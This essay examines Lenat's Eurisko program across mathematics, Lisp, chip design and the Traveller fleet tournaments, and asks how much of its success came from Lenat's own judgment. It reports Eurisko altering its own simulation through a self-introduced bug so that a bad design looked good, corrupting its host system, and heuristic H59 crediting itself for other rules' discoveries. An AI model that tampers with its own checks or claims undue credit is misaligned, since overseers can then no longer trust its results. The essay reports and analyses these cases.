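Eurisko began its work in mathematics with about 200 concepts and the fifty heuristics condensed from AM's. After about 500 hours it had considered another thousand concepts. It rated 200 of them as interesting, and people who later inspected those 200 confirmed the rating. According to Lenat, the 200 included 11 valuable new heuristics and 7 useful new kinds of slot.

The people who checked the program's choices found them reasonable. Their check is weaker evidence about the other 800 concepts, because Lenat did not report whether anyone searched those for good ideas that Eurisko had missed. He also did not say who inspected the concepts or whether they knew the program's ratings beforehand. People who know that a program has rated something highly may well look harder for a reason to agree.

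Some of Eurisko's evidence in mathematics came from running times. Eurisko could multiply two numbers quickly, but the inverse, finding all the ways to factorize a number, took a long time. From a couple of such cases it produced the sensible heuristic that it is usually worth looking for a fast way to compute an inverse, even if the program will use it only once.

Other ratings depended on built-in rules about what makes an idea interesting. One of these, which Lenat called R21, raised the rating of a class if exactly one of its members had some interesting property. R21 raised the rating of factorization because every number above one has exactly one factorization made up entirely of primes. This is the unique factorization theorem, one of the central facts about numbers. R21 also raised the rating because each number has exactly one factorization that consists of itself and 1, a fact that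 Lenat acknowledged proved less significant. Both facts met R21's condition, and judging which mattered more required an understanding of mathematics that the rule didn't contain.

Lenat did report some progress towards a better sense of importance. AM could not determine that unique factorization mattered more than Goldbach's conjecture. Eurisko found that good conjectures about a concept often involved the operation used to define it. Primes, for example, are defined by their divisors, and several good conjectures about them involve multiplication or division. For new concepts, Eurisko then gave higher initial ratings to conjectures that fitted this pattern. That would favour unique factorization, which is about multiplication, over Goldbach's conjecture, which is about addition.

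Lenat tested part of this machinery outside mathematics by giving Eurisko simplified data about Americans' incomes and spending. Eurisko used the pattern to conjecture that the middle class spends all its income. When he removed one of the heuristics involved, Eurisko never found the conjecture. This is better evidence than most of his examples because it shows that the heuristic made a difference. However, he had introduced the mathematical example by asking how a program could learn to prefer unique factorization, so he already knew which answer he wanted.

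Eurisko discovered most of its number theory concepts, and Lenat then "hand-smoothed" them, for instance by replacing a correct but slow method of factorizing numbers with an efficient one. His changes could have affected Eurisko's later ratings, because one of its heuristics rated a concept as more interesting if it allowed some normally slow operation to run quickly. Lenat did not say whether this happened.

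Lenat was disappointed with the heuristics from this work. None was both powerful and specific to set theory or number theory. He thought that either so many mathematicians had explored the area that little remained to find by simple methods, or his traditional way of organizing the mathematics was too rigid.

### Lisp programming

For the programming work, Lenat's group described 200 common Interlisp functions and about half of Eurisko's own functions as units. Eurisko could run a piece of code, change it and run it again, so it quickly got evidence about the code's speed and errors.

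Eurisko's best-known result in programming involved two functions for comparing items. EQ checks whether two items are the same object in the computer's memory, while EQUAL checks whether they have the same contents. Two copies of a book, for example, are EQUAL but not EQ. Eurisko compared examples and correctly conjectured that any two items that are EQ are also EQUAL. It then used one of its heuristics to propose adding an EQ test at the start of EQUAL to save time.

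Eurisko's change worked, which surprised Lenat because EQUAL should already have been fast when given the same object twice. The improvement revealed a small bug in Interlisp-D, the version of Lisp that Eurisko was using, and the maintainers fixed it immediately. Since Lenat had not expected the result, his opinion can't have made the change look good. But people did have to recognize that the improvement was due to a bug, and that fixing the language would help everyone who used it.

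Eurisko then searched its own code for places to replace EQUAL with EQ. This occasionally improved the code, but most replacements introduced bugs. EQ is faster because it checks less, so a program that selects only for speed will choose it even where the extra checking matters. The same thing happened with NCONC, which joins two lists by altering the first, and APPEND, which copies the first list instead. Because of these errors, Eurisko eventually defined a class of fast but dangerous functions, which Lenat thought was a useful category for human programmers too.

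Eurisko also arrived at the concept of an atom, the basic indivisible object in Lisp, by comparing the Lisp functions EQ and EQUAL. It could then overwrite part of the internal data that Lisp keeps for atoms, and doing so wrecked the system it was running on. Lenat wrote that this was hard to prevent once Eurisko had the ability.

Errors also led to a better rule about AND than the ones from the H12 case. In Lisp, AND can mean that several independent conditions must hold, or it can mean "check this first, and go on only if it is true", as when a program checks that a list has a fifth item before reading it. Dropping a condition is fairly safe in the first use and likely to cause an error in the second. After many such errors, Eurisko arrived at a heuristic that distinguished the two uses, whereas the earlier rule had forbidden replacing AND at all.

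### Chip design

The chip project began in July 1981 as a collaboration between Lenat, William Sutherland, who knew both AI and microelectronics, and James Gibbons, a Stanford professor who made some of the first chips with several stacked layers of circuits. Lenat and colleagues tried three approaches in about six months of part-time work.

In the first, Eurisko combined regions of silicon and simulated how electric charge moved through them. It quickly rediscovered well-known components such as the MOSFET transistor. This did not surprise the authors, because they had worked out much of the description language by hand and chosen its terms so that those components would be short expressions in it. Gibbons soon decided that they were working at too low a level. Going further would also have meant programming many physical equations and rules for when to use them.

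The group next described a device as a three-dimensional arrangement of tiles, each made of metal, insulator or one of three types of silicon. This description left out exact sizes and shapes, and the group relied on Gibbons to work out how to make any interesting device. Eurisko combined tiles at random and calculated how each device would behave for every possible input. It compared this behaviour with functions it already had stored, then used heuristics to look for symmetry and for savings in space, time or power.

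The random search did badly. In the third approach, Eurisko used about a hundred heuristics to choose which devices to try, and six of the first twelve were exceptionally valuable. All six came from a heuristic that made existing designs more symmetrical. Eurisko started with an ordinary transistor gate, in which a piece of metal controls whether current flows through the silicon below, and added a second piece of metal underneath. This produced a compact device that computes the logical function OR. Later variations led to a cross-shaped device that computes both OR and NAND and fits together with copies of itself in all directions. Lenat and his coauthors found it extremely unintuitive that such a device was possible.

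In April 1982, Gibbons built the cross-shaped device in his laboratory, and it worked. This is the most convincing test of any of Eurisko's chip designs, because neither the program's ratings nor its simplified simulation could affect the outcome. The test did not show how good a whole chip made from such devices would be.

One of the other five devices was not new, because Gibbons had thought of it independently and used it in the first working chip of this kind. The people who ran Eurisko also published different accounts of which heuristic found it. The 1982 article credits the symmetry rule, while Lenat credited R7, a rule that suggests making two parts of a design the same. Both could be right, since Eurisko's heuristics sometimes reached the same idea by different routes.

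The figures for how often Eurisko found a good device are harder to reconcile. Lenat and colleagues wrote that thousands of hours of random search had convinced them the rate was below one in a billion. At the 0.9 seconds they reported for each device, testing a billion would have taken 250,000 hours, so this must be an estimate. Elsewhere in the article, they wrote that heuristics raised the rate from one in 10,000 to one in ten. In 1983, Lenat reported about one interesting device for every 500 plausible candidates.

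The differences matter because the guided search took about 30 seconds per device. At one success in ten, it would have found a valuable device every five minutes, and at one in 500, every four hours or slightly more. A random search that succeeded once in 10,000 tries would have found one every two and a half hours. The one-in-500 figure may come from longer runs or a different standard, since the papers variously call the successful devices good, valuable and interesting. Without knowing who applied which standard, readers cannot tell how much the heuristics helped.

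The best devices came from a heuristic that made designs more symmetrical. Eurisko's evaluation rewarded symmetry, among other qualities, so the program was likely to rate that heuristic's products highly whether or not they were useful. The cross-shaped device was useful by other standards too, but a general hit rate could include many devices that were merely symmetrical.

Lenat had worried about giving AM unfair hints. In the chip design work, the group said openly that it was "fair" to give Eurisko as much help as possible, because the field was new and they would judge the program by its discoveries. They also reported that organizing their own thoughts for the computer had led them to find several new devices by hand.

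### A flip-flop that depended on a bug

During the random search, Eurisko reported a remarkably small design for a flip-flop, a circuit that stores a single bit. The researchers had trouble visualizing its designs, so they bought ceramic shower tiles in different colours and built models with them. The models helped them see that the device should not have worked.

Eurisko had introduced a bug while trying to improve its own code. The program was supposed to check that it had not reached the edge of the device before looking for a tile's neighbours. Lenat explained that the error came from splitting up conditions joined by AND, the same kind of change that had caused trouble elsewhere. Without the check, the simulation treated the right-hand edge as if it joined the left-hand edge upside down. The flip-flop would work if the device were given a half-twist and its ends joined to form a Möbius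 strip, but Lenat and colleagues did not consider that practical to mass-produce.

A simulation is supposed to test a program's ideas independently of the value the program assigns them. Here Eurisko had accidentally altered the simulation in a way that made a bad design look good. The protected code that Lenat added after H59 either did not exist yet or did not cover this part of the program. In a later paper, Lenat mentioned a very compact flip-flop among the results of the chip work without saying that it depended on a bug, so a reader of that paper alone would have counted it as a success.

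### Lenat's conditions for a suitable subject

The table compares the three subjects, along with Eurisko's work on its own heuristics.

| Domain | What Eurisko used to judge ideas | What people did | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Examples, running times and rules about interestingness | Confirmed the program's choices and improved its number theory by hand | 200 interesting concepts out of about 1,000, including 11 heuristics |
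| Lisp programming | Running times and errors | Described functions as units and recognized the Interlisp bug | A real bug found, and a few sound programming rules |
| Chip design | Simulated behaviour, then rules about size, speed, power and symmetry | Changed the level of description, judged what was practical and built a device | A working cross-shaped device; about one interesting candidate in 500 |
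| Heuristics | Success counts, running times and the Worth of what the rules produced | Found H59, protected some code and added rules to block harmful ones | Some useful rules among many useless ones |

Lenat had thought about which subjects would let a program judge its own ideas, and in 1981 he set out three requirements for using heuristics at all. The program must be able to gather data, similar actions must work in similar situations, and the situation must not change so fast that rules become useless soon after the program learns them. He thought the first was the hardest to meet. A program could propose experiments in molecular biology but could not carry them out. It could gather its own data in mathematics, programming and games, and about heuristics, since it could record its own behaviour.

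By 1983, Lenat had a longer list of conditions for a suitable subject. The subject should be little explored and contain many kinds of objects and operations. It should also have plenty of heuristics for generating ideas, discarding bad ones and evaluating the rest. An ordinary algorithm could do one or two of those jobs, but if it could do all three, a program like Eurisko would be unnecessary. Good ideas should be neither too common nor too rare. If one candidate in five was good, people could manage without AI, and if only one in a billion was good, the task was out of reach for computers of the 1980s. The chip work suggests that this last condition depends partly on the heuristics, since random search of the same space of designs looked hopeless.

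Above all, the program needed a way to run or simulate experiments, though a human expert could serve as a poorer substitute. Lenat gave exobiology, the study of life beyond Earth, as an example of a subject that failed this condition, because it was almost completely unexplored but offered nothing to experiment on.

A program can't discover anything that its simulation leaves out. Lenat wrote that if the simulated world follows Newton's laws, the program may rediscover those laws or find another way of stating them, but it will never arrive at Einstein's. Likewise, the tile model could not reveal a device that depended on the detailed physics of silicon, or show that a promising design would be impossible to make.

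Gibbons was important to the chip work because Eurisko had no other way to find out whether its designs would work outside the simulation. Lenat listed three-dimensional chips among the subjects that had no human experts yet, but in the same paper he called Gibbons "our expert". Gibbons knew how to make such chips, although nobody knew the best rules for designing them.

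## How the Traveller fleets were evolved and what Lenat did each morning

A ship in the Traveller war game only has to meet the requirements of a rulebook, so Eurisko didn't need anyone like Gibbons to judge its warships. If Lenat copied the rules correctly, a fleet that won in simulation should also win in an actual game, at least against a similar opponent.

### The design problem

In Trillion Credit Squadron (TCS), each player spends an imaginary trillion credits on a fleet, which then fights another player's fleet. Designing a ship means trading weapons, armour, agility, fuel and backup systems against one another, under formulas for cost and size. The ships must also work together as a fleet. For example, ships that could refuel and process fuel had to hold at least a tenth of the fleet's total fuel tonnage. In *Eurisko and TCS*, an online discussion of the tournaments, a player quoted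 further limits for 1981 from the game's booklet. A fleet could use technology up to level 12 and have up to 200 pilots, and it had to be able to make an interstellar jump of a set length.

Lenat counted about 50 parameters per ship, each with roughly ten possible values, and up to 100 different ships in a fleet. That gives 10<sup>50</sup> possible designs for a single ship, although the rules forbid many of them. Neither a systematic search nor random sampling was likely to find a good fleet.

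The game's publisher, Game Designers' Workshop, had tried linear programming, a mathematical method for finding the best way to divide limited resources. The results favored a fleet of about 20 enormous ships, and most tournament entrants chose similar fleets.

Players had few decisions to make once a battle began. They chose which ships to put in the battle line and which to hold in reserve, and they picked targets. Lenat considered most battles tactically trivial, which suited Eurisko because the better design usually won.

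Nobody connected with Eurisko had played the game or watched it before the 1981 tournament. Lenat told Johnson that he had talked to people about it and then set the program to work. So when he judged Eurisko's ideas each morning, he could draw on the rulebooks and the simulated battles, but not on any experience of playing.

### What Lenat supplied

Lenat added 146 units to Eurisko by hand, each about half a page long. Most described the rules: types of weapon, kinds of damage, and procedures for applying damage to a ship. For example, one unit held the dice rolls an energy gun needed to hit a target at short range. Lenat made it by editing the unit for missile attacks, less than 15 minutes after creating the unit for the gun itself. Writing these rule units was mostly transcription. They defined what a legal ship was and how a battle worked, but not which fleet to build.

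The names Juggernaut, Missler and Scooter look more like types of ship than rules, and Lenat's paper doesn't describe them. If he typed in a missile ship and a small fast ship before the runs began, he supplied more of the eventual fleet than his account suggests. But the names could refer to something less important, such as examples for testing the simulation.

Two of the 146 units represented new activities, playing a game and running a simulation. Lenat and his colleagues wrote three heuristics, H61 to H63, to determine when a simulated battle was over, predict its outcome, and check for battles that would never end. If one side was always stronger and its advantage kept growing, Eurisko could declare it the winner early. If the balance hardly changed for several rounds, Eurisko could declare a draw.

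Such rules were necessary because some real games had gone on for more than 400 turns without a result, as Housman (1982) reported in *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications*. But the rules also meant that some of Eurisko's wins and draws were predictions. A fleet that would eventually have broken through might have been recorded as drawing.

Eurisko also had many mutation operators, which changed the number, size or weapons of the ships in a fleet. The formulas from the rulebooks limited what these operators could produce. Finally, Lenat gave the program a starting fleet of twenty large ships. Each was fairly fast and moderately armoured, with some small weapons and one huge gun, called a spinal mount, that ran through the ship.

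Eurisko started with a fleet close to the publisher's supposed optimum and ended up with a very different one. This is good evidence that Lenat had not planted the answer in the starting fleet.

### One cycle of design and battle

Eurisko began work on the game through its ordinary agenda. The unit for playing a Traveller battle had no examples, so a general heuristic led Eurisko to look for some. To produce an example, it had to design two fleets and make them fight.

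Eurisko created each new fleet by mutating an existing one, and discarded illegal designs without simulating them. Each simulated battle took between 2 and 30 minutes. Eurisko then listed the differences between the winner and the loser, often in the design of particular ships, and proposed several general rules, each of which would have been enough reason to prefer the winning design.

Suppose the winning fleet had both thicker armour and more ships. The rules "prefer thicker armour" and "prefer more ships" would each explain the win. Eurisko would first check both rules against any relevant battles on record. If both survived, it would design one fleet with thicker armour but fewer ships and another with more ships but thinner armour, and run another battle.

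Sometimes fleet A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. When this happened, Eurisko kept all the rules involved but lowered their Worth. It then tried a very different fleet, since the cycle suggested that small changes would not help.

The mutations were random at first. Eurisko soon found that fleets did better with more ships, smaller ships and more armour, and it used these patterns to restrict later mutations. The resulting design rules were very specific, and many applied only to the 1981 version of the game. Lenat said the method of deriving rules from battles was not new. He attributed its apparent power to the representation his group had developed, which suited rules about ship design particularly well.

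Some progress came from a single battle rather than gradual adjustment. An otherwise awful fleet included a tiny, very agile ship, described as a lifeboat. The other side destroyed everything else but could not complete its victory because it kept missing the lifeboat, round after round. Including such a ship became a design rule. A more general rule then led Eurisko to search for something that could destroy the lifeboat, in case an opponent also used one.

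Eurisko's most general discovery about the game was that the best choice was usually "nearly—but not quite—extreme". A fleet could have up to 100 ships, and the final one had 96. Its main warships had an agility slightly above the minimum and carried one of each kind of small weapon, although the obvious choices were none or many.

### What the battles measured

The battles showed Eurisko how well its fleets fought, but only against its own designs. Each new fleet had to beat the previous one and a few randomly chosen ancestors, so it could have had a weakness that none of those fleets could exploit. The starting fleet and its early descendants were the closest thing to human opposition.

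The evidence about design rules was less direct, because each fleet followed many rules at once. Battles between fleets that followed different rules helped to separate the rules' effects, but the effect of one rule could depend on the others. Thicker armour, for example, might help a fleet of a hundred small ships but waste money in a fleet of twenty large ones.

Heuristics that guided the search itself, such as those for choosing what to mutate or turning battle results into design rules, were even less closely tied to battle results. They affected battles only through the fleets or rules they helped create, so a useless one could do well if the others around it were good. Battle results would not have exposed a rule like H59, which assigned itself credit for other rules' discoveries.

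Lenat's morning work dealt with heuristics rather than fleets, so he supplied his judgment where the battles gave Eurisko the least help.

### The culling and the 60/40 statement

Eurisko ran all night on one or more Xerox 1100s, personal computers designed for Lisp. Each morning, or after roughly every 12 hours of machine time, Lenat reviewed the results. He removed heuristics that he "deemed invalid or undesirable" and rewarded those he "understood and liked". His description ends with "etc.", so he may have intervened in other ways.

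These criteria involve different kinds of judgment. An invalid heuristic contains a mistake, which another person could in principle check. An undesirable one could be valid but too slow, too narrow or unpromising. Lenat rewarded heuristics based on his understanding as well as his taste, so one that worked for reasons he couldn't follow would have gone unrewarded, even if he left it in place. He did not explain how he rewarded heuristics, but the obvious way would be to raise their Worth, since Eurisko preferred rules with higher Worth when other things were equal.

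Lenat's morning deletions are in some tension with his explanation of why Eurisko did well. He thought most human designers applied rules from real life, whereas Eurisko had no common sense and so few preconceptions about what a good fleet looked like. Lenat could easily have put those preconceptions back by weeding out undesirable ideas every morning. The resulting fleet was strange, so he evidently didn't remove every strange idea, but he doesn't say in his paper how many heuristics he deleted or give examples from the fleet work.

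Lenat based his 60/40 split of the credit on this description of the culling, but said the more significant point was that "neither party could have won alone". By his account, Eurisko came up with all the innovative designs and design rules, by which he meant loopholes in the game, and recognized the significance of most of them. Lenat recognized the significance of the rest, and occasionally noticed errors in the design rules that would have wasted an inordinate amount of time before Eurisko corrected them.

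Lenat seems to have claimed his 60 per cent share mainly for recognizing good ideas and saving time. He did not claim it for inventing ships. He gave no calculation for the figure and did not say whether it also covered the 146 units and the starting fleet.

Saving time could still have been decisive, because the tournament had a fixed date. Eurisko might have lost because of a flawed rule that it would have corrected after another month. Recognizing ideas could matter even more, because a design that Eurisko undervalued might have survived only if Lenat promoted it. He did not identify any such case. It is unclear from his account of the lifeboat who first noticed that it was useful, although his general statement suggests it was probably Eurisko.

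### How many mornings

By the time Lenat wrote his paper, Eurisko had spent 1,300 hours of processor time on the fleets. That is about 108 runs of 12 hours each, so Lenat could have culled the heuristics up to 108 times. But this figure can't be the number of mornings before the first tournament.

Lenat created the unit for the energy gun on 4 June 1981, and the tournament took place over the 4 July weekend. If the main runs began only after he had entered such basic weapons, he had about 30 mornings. One computer running for 12 hours a night would have provided about 360 hours, so he would have needed three or four computers every night to reach 1,300 hours before the tournament.

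The 1,300-hour total probably includes later work, because Lenat submitted the paper in August 1982, after the second tournament, and described the hours as the time spent "by now". He also mentioned using more than one computer. If three ran on the same nights, the total would cover about 36 mornings, compared with 108 for a single computer.

Johnson reported weeks of experimentation and some 10,000 battles before the 1981 win. At two minutes each, the shortest time Lenat gave, they would take about 333 hours. A single computer running every night for a month could just have managed this, but only if nearly every battle was that short. It seems more likely that Lenat used several computers, unless the runs started before 4 June or continued during the day. If he ran several computers each night for a month, he could have looked over the heuristics about 30 times before the first tournament,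 and on some mornings he would have had the results of several runs to read.

This estimates how often he had the opportunity to make changes, not how much he changed. On most mornings he might have deleted one heuristic or dozens.

### The 1981 fleet

Munn, Clark and colleagues reproduced a list of the fleet's ships in *HG Starships*, a 1995 email discussion among Traveller players. Clark's description of the list printed in a Traveller magazine gives the same numbers and sizes, apart from rounding for the smallest ships.

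| Class | Number | Tons each | Apparent purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurisko | 75 | 11,100 | Main battle line: heavy armour and many small missile batteries |
| Garter | 4 | 12,000 | Unclear; possibly tenders to transport other ships |
| Cisor | 4 | 19,980 | Carried the fleet's four meson guns |
| Queller | 3 | 19,600 | Destroying small, agile ships |
| Wasp | 7 | 1,000 | The nearly unhittable "lifeboat" |
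| Bee | 3 | 99 | Unknown |

Lenat mentioned one small defensive ship and a couple of large ones for attacking such ships, but the list has seven Wasps and three Quellers. He may have been simplifying.

The main warships were hollowed-out asteroids, which made cheap hulls. According to Housman, who ran some tournament play, missiles cost nothing and weighed nothing under the rules, and launchers never ran out of them. He also thought spinal mounts were too expensive for what they did, because damage weakened them so quickly. Both observations are consistent with Eurisko's gradual replacement of big guns with large numbers of small missile weapons.

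Each warship also carried a single weak laser to absorb damage. When a ship had several batteries of one weapon, each hit destroyed a whole battery, but the last battery lost strength one step at a time, so a lone laser could absorb several hits. Hans Rancke, a player in the discussion that Munn and colleagues started, suspected that the fleet's weaker weapons were a form of armour, because the defender could choose which system in a category took the damage. Lenat confirmed that this was the laser's purpose. By the end of 1981, Housman was describing the trick as something designers generally did.

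In another example Lenat gave, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 became 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. The published list has no crew of 101, so this design may come from another year's fleet or from one that Eurisko never entered.

The small defensive ship was so agile that no reasonable enemy could hit it. It could be countered by a slow ship with the largest possible guidance computer and one enormous accelerator weapon. This weapon was easy to aim, but its broad beam did no harm to large armoured ships, so players usually ignored it. The slow ship was useless in most battles, but it was just accurate enough to hit a lifeboat.

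In the forum discussion *Trillion Credit Squadron, the 1981 tournament!*, where players tried to reconstruct the ships, one participant could find no use for a fighter as clumsy as the Bee and worried about having missed something. Another suggested that Lenat might not have understood the Bee either, and had left it alone to see where Eurisko was going. If so, he did not insist on understanding everything that went into the fleet.

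At the prices in the list, the 75 main warships cost 977 billion credits and the whole fleet about 1.23 trillion, which is over the limit. One participant's reconstruction of the main warship has a final price 20 per cent below the nominal cost. With that reduction on every class, the fleet would cost about 980 billion. Lenat probably listed the ships at full price but paid the discounted price.

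The fleet also depended on drop tanks, external fuel tanks that a ship could jettison. Kenneth Hagler, another player in the 1995 discussion, pointed out that none of the ships could make an interstellar jump without them. Tom R, writing to a Traveller mailing list, found a later correction to the rulebook that banned fleets from relying on drop tanks to meet the jump requirement. The organizers accepted the fleet in 1981, but players still disagree about whether it was within the spirit of the rules.

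### The tournament in San Mateo

The tournament had six knockout rounds, and each winner's fleet was fully restored before the next battle. Most other entrants had about 20 ships, each with low armour, fairly high agility and a huge gun.

The first battle followed what Lenat called the most common pattern. The opening exchange of fire reduced Eurisko's fleet from 96 ships to about 81 and the enemy's from 20 to about 15. After the next exchange, Eurisko had 70 ships and the enemy had 11. After two more, Eurisko had 46 and the enemy had 1, which it lost in the next and final round.

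Eurisko lost more ships than its opponent in the early exchanges but a smaller share of its fleet. In the first exchange, it lost about 16 per cent and its opponent lost 25 per cent. Each ship the enemy lost also reduced the fire Eurisko faced in the next round. Pete connected this with Lanchester's law, a mathematical model of combat in which larger numbers bring a disproportionate advantage.

The second opponent did some calculations and resigned without firing. Later opponents gave up in the first or second round of fire. Most battles in the tournament took two to four hours, but most of Eurisko's lasted a few minutes.

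The final was different because the opponent had a similar fleet, with heavy armour, low agility and few large weapons. But it had no very agile ships and nothing that could hit one. The rules allowed damaged ships to withdraw for repairs. Lenat explained that if Eurisko began to lose, he would leave only its very agile ship in the battle line, where the opponent couldn't hit it, repair all the others behind it, and start again. He could repeat this until Eurisko was ahead and then let the battle finish. The opponent did a few calculations and surrendered.

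Neither fleet fired a shot in the final, so the match did not test how Eurisko's fleet would have done against the opponent most like it. The small ship made Lenat's threat credible, and he credited Eurisko with all the innovative designs. But he did not say whether he or Eurisko had worked out how to combine the ship with the repair rule. Lenat himself also presented the argument to the opponent.

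Lenat wrote that the win made Eurisko the top-ranked player in the United States. *Note to Self* (2025), a war-gamer's blog post, lists two other national TCS competitions that year, in New Jersey and Wisconsin, with different winners and no play-off. The blogger thought Lenat's fleet would have beaten the other two winning fleets, which were reputedly conventional.

Eurisko had found unrealistic gaps in the rules, and many of its findings had no application outside the game. Lenat did not think it had learned anything deep about naval warfare, but he did not consider this a failing, since the aim was to win.

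### The rule changes and the 1982 fleet

The organizers then changed the rules to remove the oddities Eurisko had exploited. Most importantly, they banned repairs during a battle, which made the unhittable ship almost worthless.

Lenat told Johnson that the organizers announced the final rules only a week or so before the 1982 tournament. He said Eurisko could not have found a winning design that quickly in the first year. Many of its best designs and specific rules were now illegal or useless, but most of its general heuristics about the game still applied. Using the "nearly extreme" rule, it quickly designed a ship with practically no defences, which became a key part of the new fleet.

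If Eurisko designed the fleet in a week, Lenat had only about seven mornings to cull its heuristics. He would then have intervened much less than in 1981, which would make the second win more impressive in this respect. However, the heuristics that Eurisko carried over from the first year had survived his earlier culling, so his judgment still affected what it did.

Lenat may also have had more than a week's warning. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, White_Flame described finding Lenat's old Stanford files in a public archive, where they had been locked until his death. They include Housman's draft of possible rule changes, in a file dated 4 February 1982, five months before the tournament. The draft proposed ending repairs, limiting the supply of missiles, giving every ship some chance of being hit, and destroying small weapons completely when they were hit. The organizers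 adopted the ban on repairs, but it is unclear how many of the other changes they accepted or whether Lenat used the draft to prepare.

The draft may help explain a story about the 1982 fleet. One player in the discussion with Pete recalled accounts of the fleet scuttling its own ships to avoid penalties, and objected that the game had no rules for this. Housman had proposed letting players abandon damaged ships, and a comment on the draft suggested that a fleet's agility should depend only on ships still taking part. Under such rules, a player could make the fleet more agile by getting rid of its slow, damaged ships. Pete had independently guessed something similar, but called it speculation.

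The composition of the 1982 fleet is less certain than that of the first, because Lenat described it only in outline and neither Pete nor *Note to Self* could find a list of its ships. Most of the ships were very fast and had no armour, almost the opposite of the 1981 design. The fleet still had no large weapons, although the new rules had made them much cheaper. Experienced players jeered at it, as they had at the first one. In the final, the ships with practically no defences led the opponent to resign without firing a shot. The 1981 final had also ended without a battle.

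Lenat was looking forward to the 1983 tournament when he finished his paper, and expected a ban on drop tanks to force another complete redesign. But the organizers told him they would end the tournaments if he entered and won again. He did not want that, so he withdrew.

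## How much of the Traveller wins needed Lenat

Four explanations fit the results of the two tournaments. Eurisko may have learned heuristics good enough to win, in which case Lenat's culling only saved time. Lenat may have designed the fleets himself and used the program as a simulator to test them. The rules may have been so easy to exploit that any program that could simulate thousands of battles would have found a winning fleet. Or, as Lenat said, neither he nor Eurisko could have won alone.

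Other people saw the fleets and the battles, but Lenat is the main source for what happened inside the runs, and his descriptions can be imprecise. For example, he called the lifeboat purely defensive. A player in the forum thread *CT Only* pointed out that an enemy breaks through to the reserve once the ships in front have no weapons, so an unarmed lifeboat could not have protected the ships under repair behind it. But in the list of ships that *Note to Self* reproduces, each Wasp has a missile rating of 9, so the tactic could have worked. Gladwell's 2009 article departs further from the list, describing small ships with powerful weapons and no defences, whereas the main warships of 1981 had heavy armour. These discrepancies are a reason not to rely too heavily on Lenat's exact wording, but they don't suggest that he made up Eurisko's role.

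### Eurisko's learned heuristics

The 1982 win is the best evidence that Eurisko had learned something useful. The organizers had changed the rules, and the permitted level of technology seems to have gone up. Other players had had a full year to study the game. A program that had only found one loophole in 1981 would have had no advantage. By Lenat's account, general heuristics such as the "nearly extreme" rule carried over.

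That rule could have made the search much smaller. If each of a ship's 50 parameters can take only the value next to its maximum or next to its minimum, the 10<sup>50</sup> possible designs shrink to 2<sup>50</sup>, or about 10<sup>15</sup>. But the rule doesn't determine which of the two values to choose. Heavy armour was the right choice for most ships in 1981, but in 1982 the right choice was no armour. Those choices had to come from either the simulated battles or Lenat.

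It is also unclear how much of the rule Eurisko had learned. In *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, Lenat wrote that the fleet work made heavy use of R9, a general heuristic for studying whatever gives a function an extreme value. He had written a similar heuristic for AM, and it had led AM to prime numbers. So Eurisko probably began with the advice to look at extremes and learned from its battles to stop just short of them.

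The second fleet may also have taken longer than Lenat's account implies. He had earlier put the computing time for the first win at roughly 500 hours. If that was the total for 1981, up to 800 of the 1,300 hours he later reported came after the first tournament. Fitting 800 hours into the week after the organizers announced the final rules would have taken about five computers running day and night. Eurisko more likely worked on the problem for much of the year, perhaps using the draft rules from February. If so, the general heuristics could still have helped, but they would not have produced a winning fleet in a few days.

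Lenat did not report designing a 1982 fleet without the heuristics from 1981, so there is nothing to compare the result with. A person could have applied the "nearly extreme" heuristic as easily as the program, since it is one sentence of plain advice.

### Lenat with a simulator

Some people doubt that Eurisko worked as Lenat described, because he never released its source code. They complain that researchers and journalists took his word for it. The usual reply is that he won twice against obsessive players. The wins are good evidence that his computing helped, but it would also have helped if Eurisko had only simulated battles and Lenat had drawn the conclusions.

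A simulator alone would have been a large advantage in 1981. The tournament booklet recommended an adding machine for designing ships, though it also suggested programming a home computer. One player in *CT Only* thought running thousands of simulated battles would have needed a computer at least as powerful as the VAXes used by universities and companies. Another player, who had written a battle simulator, said it quickly showed trends a person could use to adjust a fleet. By this account, Lenat could have learned just by reading the results each morning that smaller ships and thicker armour were better.

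Lenat's judgment could have mattered to the wins even though nobody on the project had played before. He had turned long rulebooks into 146 units, so he had studied the damage tables more closely than most players would. Many of the fleet's tricks depended on details in those tables, such as the rule for crew losses. Playing experience might even have made these tricks harder to notice, by teaching people what a sensible fleet looked like.

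One player suspected that Lenat had enthusiastic help from a gaming club rather than a real AI. The player offered no evidence, and such help would contradict Lenat's statement that nobody connected with the program had even watched a game.

Of everything in the 1981 win, the repair tactic looks most like Lenat's own idea. None of the 146 units has a name that refers to repairs, a battle line or a reserve, although a unit with a more general name could have contained those rules. Eurisko also declared a draw if the balance between two fleets hardly changed for several rounds. A player in *CT Only* calculated that repairing one of the fleet's meson guns took about 43 turns. If a lifeboat was holding off the enemy alone, the simulation would probably have ended in a draw long before the repaired ships came back. Eurisko could have learned that the lifeboat survived, and Lenat could then have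 seen from the rulebook that this gave the other ships time for repairs.

Other parts of the fleet are harder to explain as Lenat's work. He gave Eurisko a conventional starting fleet, so he had no better design in mind at that point. The Queller was useful only against a type of ship that no opponent brought, and no one has found a clear purpose for the Bee. A person who designed every ship would normally have a reason for each, though one comment on *Note to Self* suggested that the Bees might have been added just to use up spare credits.

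### Rules that any search could exploit

Players had little time to explore the rules before the 1981 tournament. A participant in the forum discussion *What is a Safari Ship?* found an advertisement that listed *Trillion Credit Squadron* among the publisher's new games for that summer's conventions. Since Lenat was already entering ship data a month before his tournament, the participant inferred that competitors had received early copies. Loopholes that later became common knowledge could easily have been new to everyone at the time.

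The format also favoured fleets suited to only one battle. Another participant in the same discussion imagined a tournament in which fleets had to travel between battles and leave crippled ships behind. Lenat's warships, which needed drop tanks for their only jump, might have won the first battle but been unable to reach the second. The organizers restored every fleet after each round, so this weakness did not hurt him.

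The publisher's linear programming model favoured about 20 huge ships, but this is weak evidence that the game was difficult for ordinary methods, because the designers used the wrong kind of model. Linear programming assumes that twice as much of something costs and achieves twice as much, while Traveller's rules were full of thresholds, such as those behind the crew of 101 and the lone laser. A search that simulated battles would have met these effects whether or not it had any learned heuristics, so we can infer little from the linear model's failure about how an evolutionary search would have done.

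The 1981 runner-up's fleet is stronger evidence that the game was exploitable. It also had heavily armoured ships with few large weapons, and *Note to Self* argues that it too would have beaten all the conventional fleets. So somebody had found the main idea without Eurisko. The idea can't have been obvious, though, since six knockout rounds allow for up to 64 entrants and almost all of them brought conventional fleets.

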